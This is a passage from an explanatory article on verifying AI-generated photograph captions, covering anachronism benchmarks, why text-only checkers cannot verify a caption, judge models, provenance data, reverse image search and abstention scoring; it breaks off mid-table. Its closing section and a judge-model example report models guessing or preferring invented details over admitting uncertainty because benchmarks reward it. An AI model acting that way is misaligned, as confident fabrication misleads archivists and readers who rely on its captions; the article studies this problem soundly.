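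Some evidence comes from uncropped pictures, where the odds of detecting an inserted person were about a third lower when the model recognised the scene. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because the three strongest models answered at least 80% of text-only questions about whether a person could have attended an event. But when the models were given the pictures without a prompt to check the facts, only Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the problem in more than 10% of the edits with an inserted person. As with ViQuAE, factual knowledge was little help when a model hadn't recognised the person.

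Most archive photographs aren't famous, and nobody has edited them. But an archive that owns a famous photograph often has other frames from the same event, and a model captioning those frames is most likely to describe the famous photograph instead. Checking the caption with a second vision model may not help if both models have memorized the same picture.

### Seeing an object without using it

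A model can also detect a decisive clue but fail to draw the right conclusion from it. AnachroBench contains 1,600 photographs from eight countries, each paired with an edited copy that adds one modern object, such as a golf cart, a helicopter or a traffic cone. Each object first appeared or became common after 1930. Park and colleagues asked 18 models whether the object was in the picture and whether the scene was consistent with a stated country and period.

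One model said that a picture contained a drone but still accepted the scene as France between 1870 and 1919. The table shows how often models and people made this kind of error on edited pictures in which they had correctly noticed the object.

| Model or group | Scene wrongly accepted as consistent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9% |
| Human evaluators | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% |
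| GPT-4o | 26.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 77.2% |
| InstructBLIP (two sizes) | 100% |

The models differed greatly in how many impossible scenes they accepted, and these differences didn't match how well they saw the object. Llama 3.2 11B was the best at noticing objects in most of the countries but accepted more than three-quarters of the impossible scenes. InstructBLIP accepted all of them, which looks more like a tendency to answer "yes" than a historical judgment. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may well do better.

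When Park and colleagues inserted objects that suited the period, the four commercial models accepted between 84.3% and 99.6% of the scenes in which they noticed the object, so the better models weren't simply rejecting any picture that looked edited. Gemini models helped build the benchmark, which could have favoured them, but they still led when a different company's image model inserted the objects.

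The kind of object also affected how often the models rejected a scene. Averaged over all the models, they detected traffic cones about as often as helicopters. But they rejected only 20.1% of the scenes in which they had detected a cone, compared with 59.9% for helicopters. Perhaps texts link helicopters to a period of history more often than they do traffic cones.

For the 84 difficult photographs, the researchers also told six models when the object was invented or became common. GPT-4o's success rate, which required correct answers for both the original and the edited picture, rose from 10.7% to 92.9%. Llama 3.2 11B stayed at 4.8%. GPT-4o could evidently apply the date once it was given, but the experiment can't show whether the model had lacked the fact or failed to recall it.

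The models' explanations suggest that they left evidence unused when they answered wrongly. When Park and colleagues asked for the evidence behind each judgment on the edited pictures, 165 of 175 correct answers mentioned the modern object, but only 28 of 329 wrong answers did. A model may therefore accept a date of 1910 for a street scene containing a jeep, even if it would correctly say the jeep is there when asked.

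## Why can a text-only model not check the caption?

A text-only checker can test whether a caption agrees with known facts about the world, but not whether it is true of a particular photograph, because the caption is the checker's only information about that photograph. A more capable language model would have the same limit.

### The argument

The argument uses five expressions:

- C is the text of the caption.
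- V is the checker's verdict, such as "accept", "reject" or a score.
- "Match" means that every claim in the caption is true of the photograph it accompanies.
- P(match | C) is the probability of a match given the text. It equals the share of true captions among all the cases in which the captioning model writes exactly this text.
- P(match | C, V) is the same probability for someone who also has the verdict.

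For a text-only checker, the last two are equal:

P(match | C, V) = P(match | C)

The checker computes V from C, its training and perhaps some random choices. If the captioning model writes the same text for two photographs, and the text is true of only one of them, the checker is equally likely to accept it in both cases. In symbols, P(V | C, match) = P(V | C). Bayes' rule then gives the result:

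P(match | C, V) = P(match | C) × P(V | C, match) / P(V | C) = P(match | C)

Verdicts can still be useful to people. P(match | C) already reflects everything known about the world, including who flew on which mission. An editor who doesn't know the Apollo crews can learn from the verdict that a caption is impossible, but that information comes from history, not from the photograph.

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, expresses the same limit. The photograph influences the caption, and the caption influences the verdict, but the photograph has no other route to the verdict. If X stands for the facts about the photograph and I for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, then:

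I(X; V) ≤ I(X; C)

Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show the crew of Apollo 10 or Apollo 12, and the captioning model names the right crew 60% of the time. Identifying the crew takes one bit of information, and the caption supplies only about 0.03 bits. A text-only checker sees only the caption, so however good it is, its verdict can't contain more information than that about who is in the picture.

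### The Apollo captions in numbers

Caption C in the Apollo example puts the Apollo 10 crew on Apollo 12, so it is false whatever the photograph shows. P(match | C) is therefore zero, and a competent checker will reject the caption.

Caption A names the Apollo 12 crew and caption B names the Apollo 10 crew, and both are consistent with the historical record. In an invented example, an archive has 100 photographs of each crew walking to the launch pad, and the captioning model names the right crew 60% of the time. It writes caption A for 60 of the Apollo 12 photographs and 40 of the Apollo 10 ones, and caption B for the rest. Each caption is therefore true in 60 of the 100 cases in which it appears, so the most a checker that sees only the text can correctly report is a 60% probability for either caption.

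| Checker's rule | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Accept every caption | 120 |
| Accept A and reject B | 100 |
| Accept or reject at random | 100 on average |
| Reject every caption | 80 |

No rule based on the text alone can do better than accepting every caption. The checker would still be useful if the model also made impossible claims like the one in caption C. With 20 such captions added, 120 of the 220 captions would be true, or about 55%. Rejecting those 20 would bring the share back up to 60%, but the checker could not raise it further.

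Asking the checker to correct caption C could make the caption less accurate. The pad and launch time in caption C are those of Apollo 12, so a language model would probably replace the astronauts' names, which produces caption A. That is the right correction for S69-58881. But if the photograph showed Stafford, Young and Cernan, the names would have been the only correct part, and the edited caption would contain no contradiction for a later reviewer to find.

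Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) built *NewsCLIPpings*, a large dataset with the same structure, from pictures in the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Each caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a similar one from another story. For instance, their software matched a caption about Angela Merkel to a picture of a different politician, Ingeborg Berggreen-Merkel. A checker that always gives the same verdict on the same text will be right exactly half the time on this dataset.

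A model that has the image can score better than a text-only model, but it won't necessarily do so. With all the kinds of mismatch mixed together, a model given both image and text recognised about 70% of the true pairs and 50% of the false ones, an average of 60%. Current models may do much better. *VERITE* (2023), another benchmark for misleading image captions, reports that detectors trained on mismatched pairs averaged 52.5% when they had only the text.

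### When the wording gives hints

P(match | C) can differ from one caption to another, and a text-only checker can use that difference. Luo and colleagues found strong hints of this kind in TamperedNews, an earlier dataset whose creators made false articles by swapping names. Swapping names can leave odd combinations in the text, as in caption C. One task was to choose which of two articles belonged to an image. For one set of swapped people, a text-only model given only the names in the articles chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the original system, which also used the image. For one set of swapped places, the text-only model scored 96% and the original system 76%.

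The hints can also be unrelated to the facts. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) collected 545 images from Nepali media, each with one true and one misleading caption. A text-only model scored 94.65 out of 100, about the same as the best model that also used the images. But a simple classifier based on punctuation and other stylistic features scored 92.5, and retraining the text-only model on captions without punctuation lowered its score by about 21 points.

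Most of the captions came from fact-checking articles, so the text-only model had probably learned how fact-checkers write up false claims and corrections. That wouldn't help with captions A and B, because a captioning model writes true and false captions in much the same style.

Base rates, or how common each subject is in a collection, are a more legitimate hint. Suppose the archive has 90 photographs of the Apollo 12 crew and ten of the Apollo 10 crew, and the captioning model still captions 60% of each group correctly. Caption A will then be true in 54 of 58 cases (93%) and caption B in six of 42 (14%). A checker with this information can accept every caption A, reject every caption B, and be right in 90 of the 100 cases.

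The new information is about the collection as a whole rather than any one photograph. The checker rejects all six correct captions for Apollo 10 photographs and accepts the four that wrongly say Apollo 12. Its overall accuracy looks good, but it fails on the rarer subject, which may be the one a researcher is looking for.

Base rates can also inflate test scores. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the images in a benchmark with random noise, and models still averaged more than 95% on the ordinary questions because the usual answer was nearly always right.

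### More captions and independent records

A checker can do better if it receives several captions of the same photograph. How much the captions vary depends on the picture, so the variation can provide information that a single caption doesn't.

In another invented example, a fifth of the photographs contain a clear clue, such as a legible mission patch, and the captioning model always names the right crew for these. For the rest, it picks one of two crews at random, so it is right 60% of the time overall. The archive then asks for five captions of each photograph. Out of 1,000 photographs, all five captions will agree for the 200 with a clue and, by chance, for about 50 of the others. The shared answer will be right for about 225 of these 250, or 90%. When the captions disagree, the chance that any one of them is right falls to 50%.

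This works only if the model's errors vary. If it misreads a face the same way each time, all five captions will name the same wrong man. In this example, if the model repeated a single guess for each photograph, the captions would always agree and the probability would stay at 60%. Disagreement is often a more useful sign than agreement. Comparing Grok's contradictory answers about the girl pleading for food in Gaza City would have shown that at least one was wrong, though not which.

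An independent archive record helps more because the person who wrote it had evidence that the captioning model lacked. Suppose such records list the right mission for 98% of photographs, their errors are unrelated to the model's, and both missions are equally common. If the record for a photograph lists Apollo 12, the probability that caption A has the right crew rises from 60% to 98.7%, and the probability for caption B falls to 3%.

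P(match | C, R) = P(C | crew named in C) × P(R | crew named in C) / sum over both crews of P(C | crew) × P(R | crew)

Here R is the record. For caption A, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.98 / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02). The checker still has no access to the image, but the record is a second source of information about it. If someone had copied the record from an earlier generated caption, the two sources would not be independent, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

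If the text includes even a catalogue number, such as "S69-58881", a language model may recall NASA's caption for it from its training data. The model may also invent a caption, so the archive would still need to look up the record.

### Passing on a description

A vision-language model could also describe the photograph for the text-only checker, but a correct description can still leave out the detail needed to check the caption.

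One picture in the Tow Center's test of chatbots on news photographs, by Sergey Ponomarev for the New York Times, shows a house in Azgour, Morocco, that an earthquake destroyed in September 2023. CJR reports that ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model, in Deep Research mode, labelled it as a photograph from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The words "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fit both Ponomarev's picture and an AP photograph by Andrew Marienko of a kitchen in Kharkiv after shelling.

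Reasoning about those words could not have distinguished Azgour from Kharkiv. The pictures differ in many ways, and a reverse image search compares their visual patterns directly. A longer description might have included a distinguishing detail, such as the style of the tiles, but the writer has to know which details will matter.

The description "Three astronauts in white spacesuits leave a building" also fits captions A and B. A checker could use it to reject a caption that mentions four astronauts, but not to decide which crew is in the picture.

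A description can also be wrong. If a captioning model mistakes Conrad for Stafford, it may also describe an Apollo 10 patch that isn't legible or isn't there. The checker would then accept caption B because it agrees with the description, although both texts come from the same mistake. In the example with 200 photographs, if the description always repeated the caption's identification, the two would always agree, but only 60% of the captions would be right.

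Image descriptions do help text-only models with some judgments. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a benchmark that compares models' ratings of answers about images with human ratings, found that text-only judges did much better when given a detailed description of the image than when given no visual information. With descriptions, their ratings had a correlation of 0.435 with the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

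A description works less well when the possible images are similar. Ahmed and colleagues studied models that answer without the right image, using a judge to decide whether a model had responded as if it had the right one. They ran the same judge twice, once with mostly machine-written captions and once with the images. The verdicts agreed in 97.9% of cases. Agreement was 99.8% for blank images, 98.3% for images from a different subject area, and 95.5% for wrong images from the same subject area as the right one. A caption is usually enough to tell a bird from a chest X-ray, but two crews in identical suits outside the same building are much harder to tell apart in words.

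### Text-only judges with human references

Researchers have used text-only judges successfully by giving them reference texts from people who had seen the image. In *CLAIR*, Chan, Petryk and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a generated caption and a set of human captions, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to describe the same image and give a reason.

On one standard dataset, CLAIR's average score from three language models had a rank correlation of 0.627 with human ratings. The correlation between human raters was 0.736, and the best measure that used the image reached 0.549. CLAIR was weaker at choosing between two correct human captions, where it matched people's preferences 57.7% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a measure with access to the image. Occasionally the language model returned a message that it couldn't judge the caption because it couldn't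 see the image.

*A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* (2024) points out that CLAIR needs human reference captions. The paper's own method generates a new image from the caption and compares it with the original. This check does use the original image, but captions A and B would probably produce similar images.

The references also have to contain the disputed fact. MS-COCO captions don't name people, so they can't show whether a man is Conrad or Stafford. NASA's alt text for S69-58881, which describes three waving astronauts, would support captions A and B equally. NASA's full caption would distinguish between them, but an archive that already has a reliable caption for a photograph has little need for a generated one.

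Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* when they built MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test with 96 questions about images. They used GPT-4 as the judge, but its public interface accepted only text at the time, so for each question they gave it a list of the kinds of object in the image and a human answer. GPT-4's assessments of two of the models matched human judgments in 94% of cases.

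Other researchers found the text-only judge less reliable. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) describes a manual review of MMHal-Bench results for two models, where the reviewers disagreed with GPT-4 in 21 of 96 cases. In one case, the human answer said only that there were four people. A model described them as "a man, a woman, and two children", and GPT-4 wrongly marked this as a hallucination. In another, a model invented a side view of a backpack and GPT-4 missed the error. Neither human answer had enough detail to settle the case, so the researchers gave the newer GPT-4o the images as well.

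To create training examples of bad answers, the same researchers also told GPT-4 to change correct answers so that someone without the image couldn't recognise the mistake. One example in their instructions replaces the title of a quilting book with the title of a plausible but different sewing book. Caption B contains this kind of error.

Reference answers remain common in benchmarks. *CHASD* (2026) still used the MMHal-Bench instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. *FREAK* (2026), another hallucination benchmark, gives its judge the image but tells it to use only the supplied answers, not its own observation. This is sensible if the answers are reliable, because it prevents the judge's visual errors from affecting the score, but an uncatalogued photograph has no reference answer.

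### Judges with and without the image

*The Cost of Language* (2026) tested two Gemini models on 79 multiple-choice questions about pictures, with and without the images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 93.7% correctly with the images and 48.1% without them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 81.0% and 44.3%. The paper used only questions on which its method had corrected another model's answer, and some settings also differed between the runs with and without images, so the gaps may not apply to other questions.

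Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found much smaller gaps. They asked judges to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image and measured how often the choice matched human preferences. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. The table shows results for four of the judges on *MLLM-as-a-Judge* and a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench.

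| Judge | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, with image | *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, without | VL-RewardBench, with image | VL-RewardBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

These results may understate how much a checker needs the image, because the wording gave strong hints. In about two-thirds of the cases on the first benchmark, people preferred the answer that was also more informative, and GPT-4o agreed with them 85.3% of the time in those cases. When people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the other one was wrong, GPT-4o agreed only 26.3% of the time, even though it had the image.

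In an example close to the problem of names in captions, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park, which wasn't visible in the photograph. One answer was that the name couldn't be seen, and the other was an invented name, supposedly written on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, correctly answered that the name couldn't be determined from the image. A judge like this could favour caption B over an honest caption that reads only "three astronauts".

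Adding a generated caption to the judge's input made little difference. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 66.5% to 65.8% on the first benchmark and from 61.1% to 59.4% on the second. Zou and colleagues got better results by having the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected text. For instance, an unsupported "Boeing 747" was changed to "a commercial airliner". This method raised GPT-4o's agreement on the first benchmark to 75.8%. When the more informative answer was misleading, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

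Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, calculate how well a judge could do without using the image at all. They take a correct chain of reasoning about a picture and make a copy with one false visual claim. The judge passes if it gives the correct version a higher score. If the wording contains no hint, a judge that ignores the image is as likely to prefer one version as the other, and ties count as failures:

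pass rate without the image = (1 − share of ties) / 2

The pass rate can therefore be at most 50%, and with ties in a fifth of the cases it would be 40%. The nine judges tested all had the images, and their average pass rates ranged from 48% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 50%. These averages give equal weight to four datasets, two of which have only 16 and 22 questions, and they can hide large differences between datasets. Llama 3.2 Vision passed every time on one of the small datasets, so it evidently used those images.

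Persuasive text can also affect a judge that has the image. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29.7% when a plausible explanation was added. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations mainly made them more willing to accept any answer. With the same plain explanations, two judges rejected more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%.

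The images still helped the judges. Cai and colleagues replaced them with blank ones for 11 judges under four conditions, with and without explanations. In 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition, the judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d′.

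## What evidence can confirm or refute a caption?

To check a caption, a reviewer needs evidence linked to the photograph independently of the caption, such as the photographer's log or a name on the back of the print. A history of the Apollo programme has no such link, but it becomes useful once other evidence has established which mission the photograph shows.

### Archive records and writing

An original archive record can confirm or refute more claims than any other source, because its writer often knew the photographer or had the photographer's notes. It may be the only evidence for facts the picture doesn't show, such as the photographer's name.

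Records also contain errors. For one Apollo 12 portrait, NASA's record and caption give dates more than two months apart. A record may also include someone's later conclusion. *Photo Sleuth* (Mohanty, Thames and colleagues, 2019) describes how the face-matching website Civil War Photo Sleuth matched a Library of Congress portrait of an unidentified assistant surgeon from the American Civil War with a portrait that Francis M. Eveleth had autographed, and how the library then added his name to its record. The identification looks sound, but the record is not a fully independent test of the website, because the name came partly from the website's own match.

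Writing on a print can confirm or refute a name, date or place in a caption, depending on who wrote it and when. An autograph is strong evidence of identity, but a name in a later owner's handwriting may be a guess. A date stamp on a newspaper print may give the day of publication rather than the day the photograph was taken, and a photographer's stamp identifies the studio but not the sitter's home town.

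Writing in the scene, such as a tail number, can also settle a claim, but a reader, human or machine, can misread either kind.

### Data in the image file

Digital cameras store metadata in the image file, usually including the time and camera model and sometimes the coordinates. The metadata can settle when and where someone took a recent photograph, if the camera's clock and location were right. But anyone can edit it, and many websites remove it. For an old print, the file may give only the date of the scan.

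Signed provenance data makes changes easier to detect. Under a standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program attaches a record to the image. The record contains statements about the image, such as when it was taken and later edits, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The camera or program signs the record with a secret key. Another program can check the signature using a public certificate and recompute the hash to see whether the image has changed.

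A valid signature shows whose key signed the record and that the signed content is unchanged, but not that its statements are true. If an agency signed caption B together with S69-58881, the signature would be valid even though the caption names the wrong crew.

Missing provenance data isn't evidence that an image is fake, because screenshots and many websites remove the data, and no camera recorded it in 1969. An archive could digitally sign its scans, which would let users confirm that a copy and its catalogue entry came from that archive.

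### What a reverse image search matches

A simple technique shows how a search engine can find copies of a picture, although search engines don't publish all their methods. A program shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. A resized copy produces nearly the same 64 digits, while an unrelated picture typically differs in about half of them. Cropping can defeat this method, so a search engine also needs ways to match parts of a picture.

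Another method uses an encoder to turn each picture into a vector and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical pictures have a similarity score of 1, but pictures of similar scenes can also score highly. Photographs of two different Apollo crews outside the same building probably would. So a reviewer has to confirm that a match is the same photograph, for instance by comparing the positions of hands and background figures.

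Image matching doesn't use the words on a page, so a match shows that the page contains the picture but doesn't confirm the caption. A social media post that repeated Grok's false claim about Yemen could contain the same pixels as AFP's original photograph from Gaza. Ten pages with the same caption may all have copied it from one source. The most useful match is usually the page closest to the photographer, such as the agency's own archive.

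An earlier copy of a picture online can refute a caption's date, even if the caption on that page is wrong. If a reliably dated page contained the picture in 2018, the picture can't show an event in 2025. But an old print may first appear online decades after the event it shows, and an unpublished print may have no online copy.

### Establishing the context first

Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, combine reverse image search with other evidence. Their system predicts the true context of an image before judging its caption:

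1. It collects captions from web pages that contain the same picture or a very similar one.
2. It looks for Wikipedia entries whose names or pictures resemble the image.
3. A vision-language model describes the whole image and the objects in it.
4. A language model, Llama 3, uses this evidence to predict the image's source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event. It can answer "Unknown" for any of them.
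5. If the date or location is missing, the system searches Wikipedia for an answer based on the other items.
6. A model compares the caption with the predicted context and gives a verdict.

The system skips the last step for some captions. For example, it accepts a caption if the reverse image search finds exactly the same caption with the picture. This works when the page is reliable, but the system would also accept a false caption that a website had already published. Tonglet and colleagues warn that captions from the web may contain misinformation.

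COVE was tested on 624 images from real fact-checks, each with one true and one false caption. With Llama 3 as the judge, it reached 58.2% accuracy, the highest of the systems tested, although guessing would give 50%. It caught 83.3% of the false captions but accepted only 33.0% of the true ones.

When the researchers supplied the true context, accuracy rose to 95.9%. The task was easier than it would be in practice because GPT-4 had written the true captions from the same context data. Still, the increase suggests that finding the context is much harder than comparing a caption with it.

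COVE depends heavily on captions from the web. On a sample of news photographs, the full system scored 48.2 out of 100 for dates and 55.7 for locations. Without web captions or the Wikipedia search in step 5, the scores fell to 9.6 and 14.8. Most of that loss came from removing the web captions, and an unpublished archive photograph wouldn't have any.

The predicted context can also help people check other captions for the same picture. Tonglet and colleagues asked three students to judge 90 new captions for 30 pictures. The students' majority verdict was right for 34.4% of the captions without the context and 85.6% with it. Three other students improved from 38.9% to 60.0% with another system's explanations of why an earlier caption was false. The experiment used only pictures for which the system had correctly rejected a false caption, so the contexts may have been better than usual. But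 the result is a good reason for an archive to keep the facts it has established about a photograph as well as its verdict on a caption.

### Comparing faces with identified photographs

Comparing a picture with identified photographs can settle who or what it shows, and sometimes where it was taken. On the website Civil War Photo Sleuth, a user uploads a soldier's portrait and tags details such as the coat colour and shoulder straps. The site selects soldiers whose service records fit the tags, then lists those whose portraits resemble the face. The user compares the candidates and decides whether any of them match.

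In the first month after the launch in August 2018, users matched unidentified portraits to 88 soldiers already in the database. An expert on Civil War photographs, who was also one of the study's authors, judged 13 of these identities to be wrong:

| Other evidence for the identity | Identities | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name on the photograph and an identified duplicate | 17 | 0 |
| Identified duplicate only | 13 | 0 |
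| Name on the photograph only | 21 | 1 |
| Neither | 37 | 12 |

About a third of the identities were wrong for images with neither a name nor a duplicate. The expert's verdicts are also least certain for this group because they relied more on judging the faces.

Luther's *Evidence-Based Tips for Using Civil War Photo Sleuth*, written by the website's creator, reports another test, which used pairs of photographs of known soldiers. Face matching ranked the correct portrait first for 25 of 30 pairs (the separate results add up to 24) and missed four completely. Searches for white soldiers also returned an average of 477 wrong candidates.

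In this test, the correct soldier was always in the database. In ordinary use he may be missing, and the website can still return a long list of similar faces. Filters based on service records shorten the list, but in one case a filter removed the correct match because a record was wrong. Luther also told the journalist Amy Loeffler that the face-matching software, which was trained mostly on modern images, has trouble with faces in profile, a common pose in the mid-19th century.

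The case of William H. Baldwin shows what human research can add. David Morin, a collector, bought an unidentified officer's portrait that had a New Hampshire photographer's stamp. The top match in his search was Baldwin, who had served in a New York regiment. Morin was sceptical until he discovered that Baldwin had grown up in New Hampshire. Months later, one of the researchers found another copy with Baldwin's name on the back. If Morin had used the stamp to limit his search to New Hampshire regiments, he would have excluded Baldwin.

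The website now has over 60,000 images. *SleuthTalk* (Yuan, Mohanty and Luther, 2026) cites earlier work which found that correct matches often ranked below the top five or even the top 50. Yuan and colleagues added private workspaces where small groups could compare candidates and vote. Six participants created nine projects. One group reached the required majority, but no project ended with a confirmed identity. Leaving a portrait unidentified may sometimes be the right result. The paper notes that wrong identifications have led to false family trees and affected what people think a photograph is worth.

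### A second vision model

A second vision-language model can use details in the image that a text-only checker doesn't receive, so it could reject caption B if it recognised Conrad. But it may make the same mistake as the first model, especially if both have memorised the same famous picture.

Suppose two models each choose between the same two crews and are each right 60% of the time. When they agree, their choice will be right 69% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they always make the same errors.

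The SHROOM-Visions competition tested how well systems can mark the unsupported parts of answers about images. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, report results from 27 teams. Each system had to estimate, for every character in an answer, the probability that it belonged to a hallucination. One measure was the correlation between these estimates and the annotators' markings. Another was the overlap:

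overlap = characters that both marked / characters that either marked

*Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) gives the example of a picture of three apples with the answer "There are five apples and a banana". The unsupported parts, "five" and "a banana", make up 12 of the 34 characters. A system that marked only "five" would score 4/12, or 0.33, while one that marked the whole sentence would score slightly higher, at 12/34, or 0.35.

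The best average scores across four languages were 0.58 for correlation and 0.51 for overlap, where 1 is perfect. In English, a baseline that marked nothing scored about 0.16 on both, because some answers contained no hallucinations. Two text-only systems reached correlations of 0.35 and 0.37, while the best system, which used the images, reached 0.55. The images probably helped, but the systems also differed in other ways, and the 0.55 score had a wide margin of error (0.41 to 0.69).

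The winning entry in French, Italian and Chinese, described in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026), combined five vision-language models and kept a marking if at least two of them agreed on it. When all five models flagged a character of text, an average of 2.07 of the three annotators had marked it too, compared with 0.11 when no model did.

Adding classifiers that used the internal activations of vision-language models didn't improve the committee of detectors overall, because the classifiers made errors too similar to those of the existing models. Ehsan and colleagues also warn that the committee can miss long, fluent hallucinations if too few of its models detect them.

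In an earlier test by Mickus and colleagues, who built the competition's dataset, the model Gemma 3 labelled errors in its own answers about as accurately as errors in other models' answers (54%, compared with 46–57%). So a model isn't necessarily worse at checking its own work, but these questions were mostly about unusual objects and misleading premises, not the identities of people in old photographs.

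Ehsan and colleagues found that some correct place names count as hallucinations in this dataset because the annotators also marked true claims that nobody could verify from the image. A system trained on these labels can show an archivist which claims need other evidence, but not which are false.

Some checkers therefore receive more than the image. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) argue that the image alone isn't enough for reliable detection, so they also give their checker a human-written description as a reference. This lets the system correct a wrong name, such as Steve Jobs for Steve Wozniak, but like text-only judges, it needs a reference that contains the correct name.

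### Correcting names with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka". *Beyond Generation* (Hossain, 2025) used one to correct captions generated by a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B. The system extracts the names from a caption and looks for the same or similar names in the graph. It then checks the relationships between them and prompts the model to rewrite the caption using the verified facts.

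On 100 images, the number of invented entities fell from 55 to 38. Hossain reports a 31.8% reduction, but these counts give 30.9%. The system was a prototype for landmark images, and its hand-built graph already included the landmarks shown in 60% of the dataset. Hossain also treated absence from the graph as one sign that an entity was invented, so the measure partly depended on the graph's coverage.

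A knowledge graph can correct a caption that puts Lalbagh Fort in the wrong city, but it can't confirm that the photograph shows Lalbagh Fort. The system would find every relationship in caption B correct if it had a graph of the Apollo missions.

### Checking caption B

The quickest way to check caption B is to look up the catalogue number, S69-58881, because most of the caption's claims depend on the mission. NASA's entry lists the mission as Apollo 12. The reviewer should then compare NASA's copy with the photograph being captioned, in case someone has attached the number to the wrong picture.

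| Claim in caption B | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The picture shows the Apollo 10 crew | False | NASA's entry; a legible mission patch would also refute it |
| They are leaving the Manned Spacecraft Operations Building at Kennedy Space Center | True | NASA's caption; identified photographs of the same doorway could support it |
| John W. Young is in the lead | False | NASA's caption names Charles Conrad Jr.; identified portraits allow a comparison |
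| The others are commander Thomas P. Stafford and Eugene A. Cernan | False | NASA's caption names Richard F. Gordon Jr. and Alan L. Bean; identified portraits allow a comparison |
| The van is going to Pad B, where the Apollo 10 spacecraft is waiting | False | NASA's caption and the Apollo 12 launch log give Pad A and the Apollo 12 spacecraft |
| Liftoff is at 12:49 p.m. EDT on 18 May 1969 | False | The launch log gives 11:22 a.m. EST on 14 November 1969 |

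A reverse image search could lead to the same NASA page if the catalogue number were missing. It could also find the similar photograph of the Apollo 10 crew, S69-35315, whose caption would appear to confirm caption B. The reviewer would have to notice that the pictures are different.

Now suppose no archive record or captioned copy of the photograph survived. A legible Apollo 12 patch would be strong evidence against caption B, and a reviewer could then find the crew, pad and launch time in general histories of the mission. If the patch were illegible but the faces were clear, the reviewer could compare them with identified portraits of the astronauts. A match with Conrad, Gordon and Bean would refute the names in caption B.

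Identifying the three men in a picture as the Apollo 12 crew wouldn't prove that it shows the launch of Apollo 12. The same men were the backup crew for Apollo 9, and Apollo crews also put on their suits for countdown rehearsals. Without a record or a clue in the scene, both the exact day and the claim that the men were on their way to a launch would remain uncertain.

If neither the patch nor the faces were clear, the suits might narrow the date to a few years, but they wouldn't identify the mission, because the crews of Apollo 10 and Apollo 12 wore the same type. Other photographs might still identify the building, but a reviewer could not confirm or refute the names, mission, pad or exact date in caption B.

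## Can a model learn to leave out what it does not know?

If nothing in a photograph or its records identifies the crew, the most accurate caption leaves their names out. Leaving a fact out, or saying that it is unknown, is called abstention. Models can learn to abstain, but most tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for it.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than a blank. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks in 2025. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

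Developers use accuracy scores to choose training data, methods and models, so models can keep guessing even after training meant to stop it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose answer has a probability p of being right:

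expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of a crew's name would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by writing it, so it should leave the name out. The table shows the same 60% guess under four penalties.

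| t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for naming the crew | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
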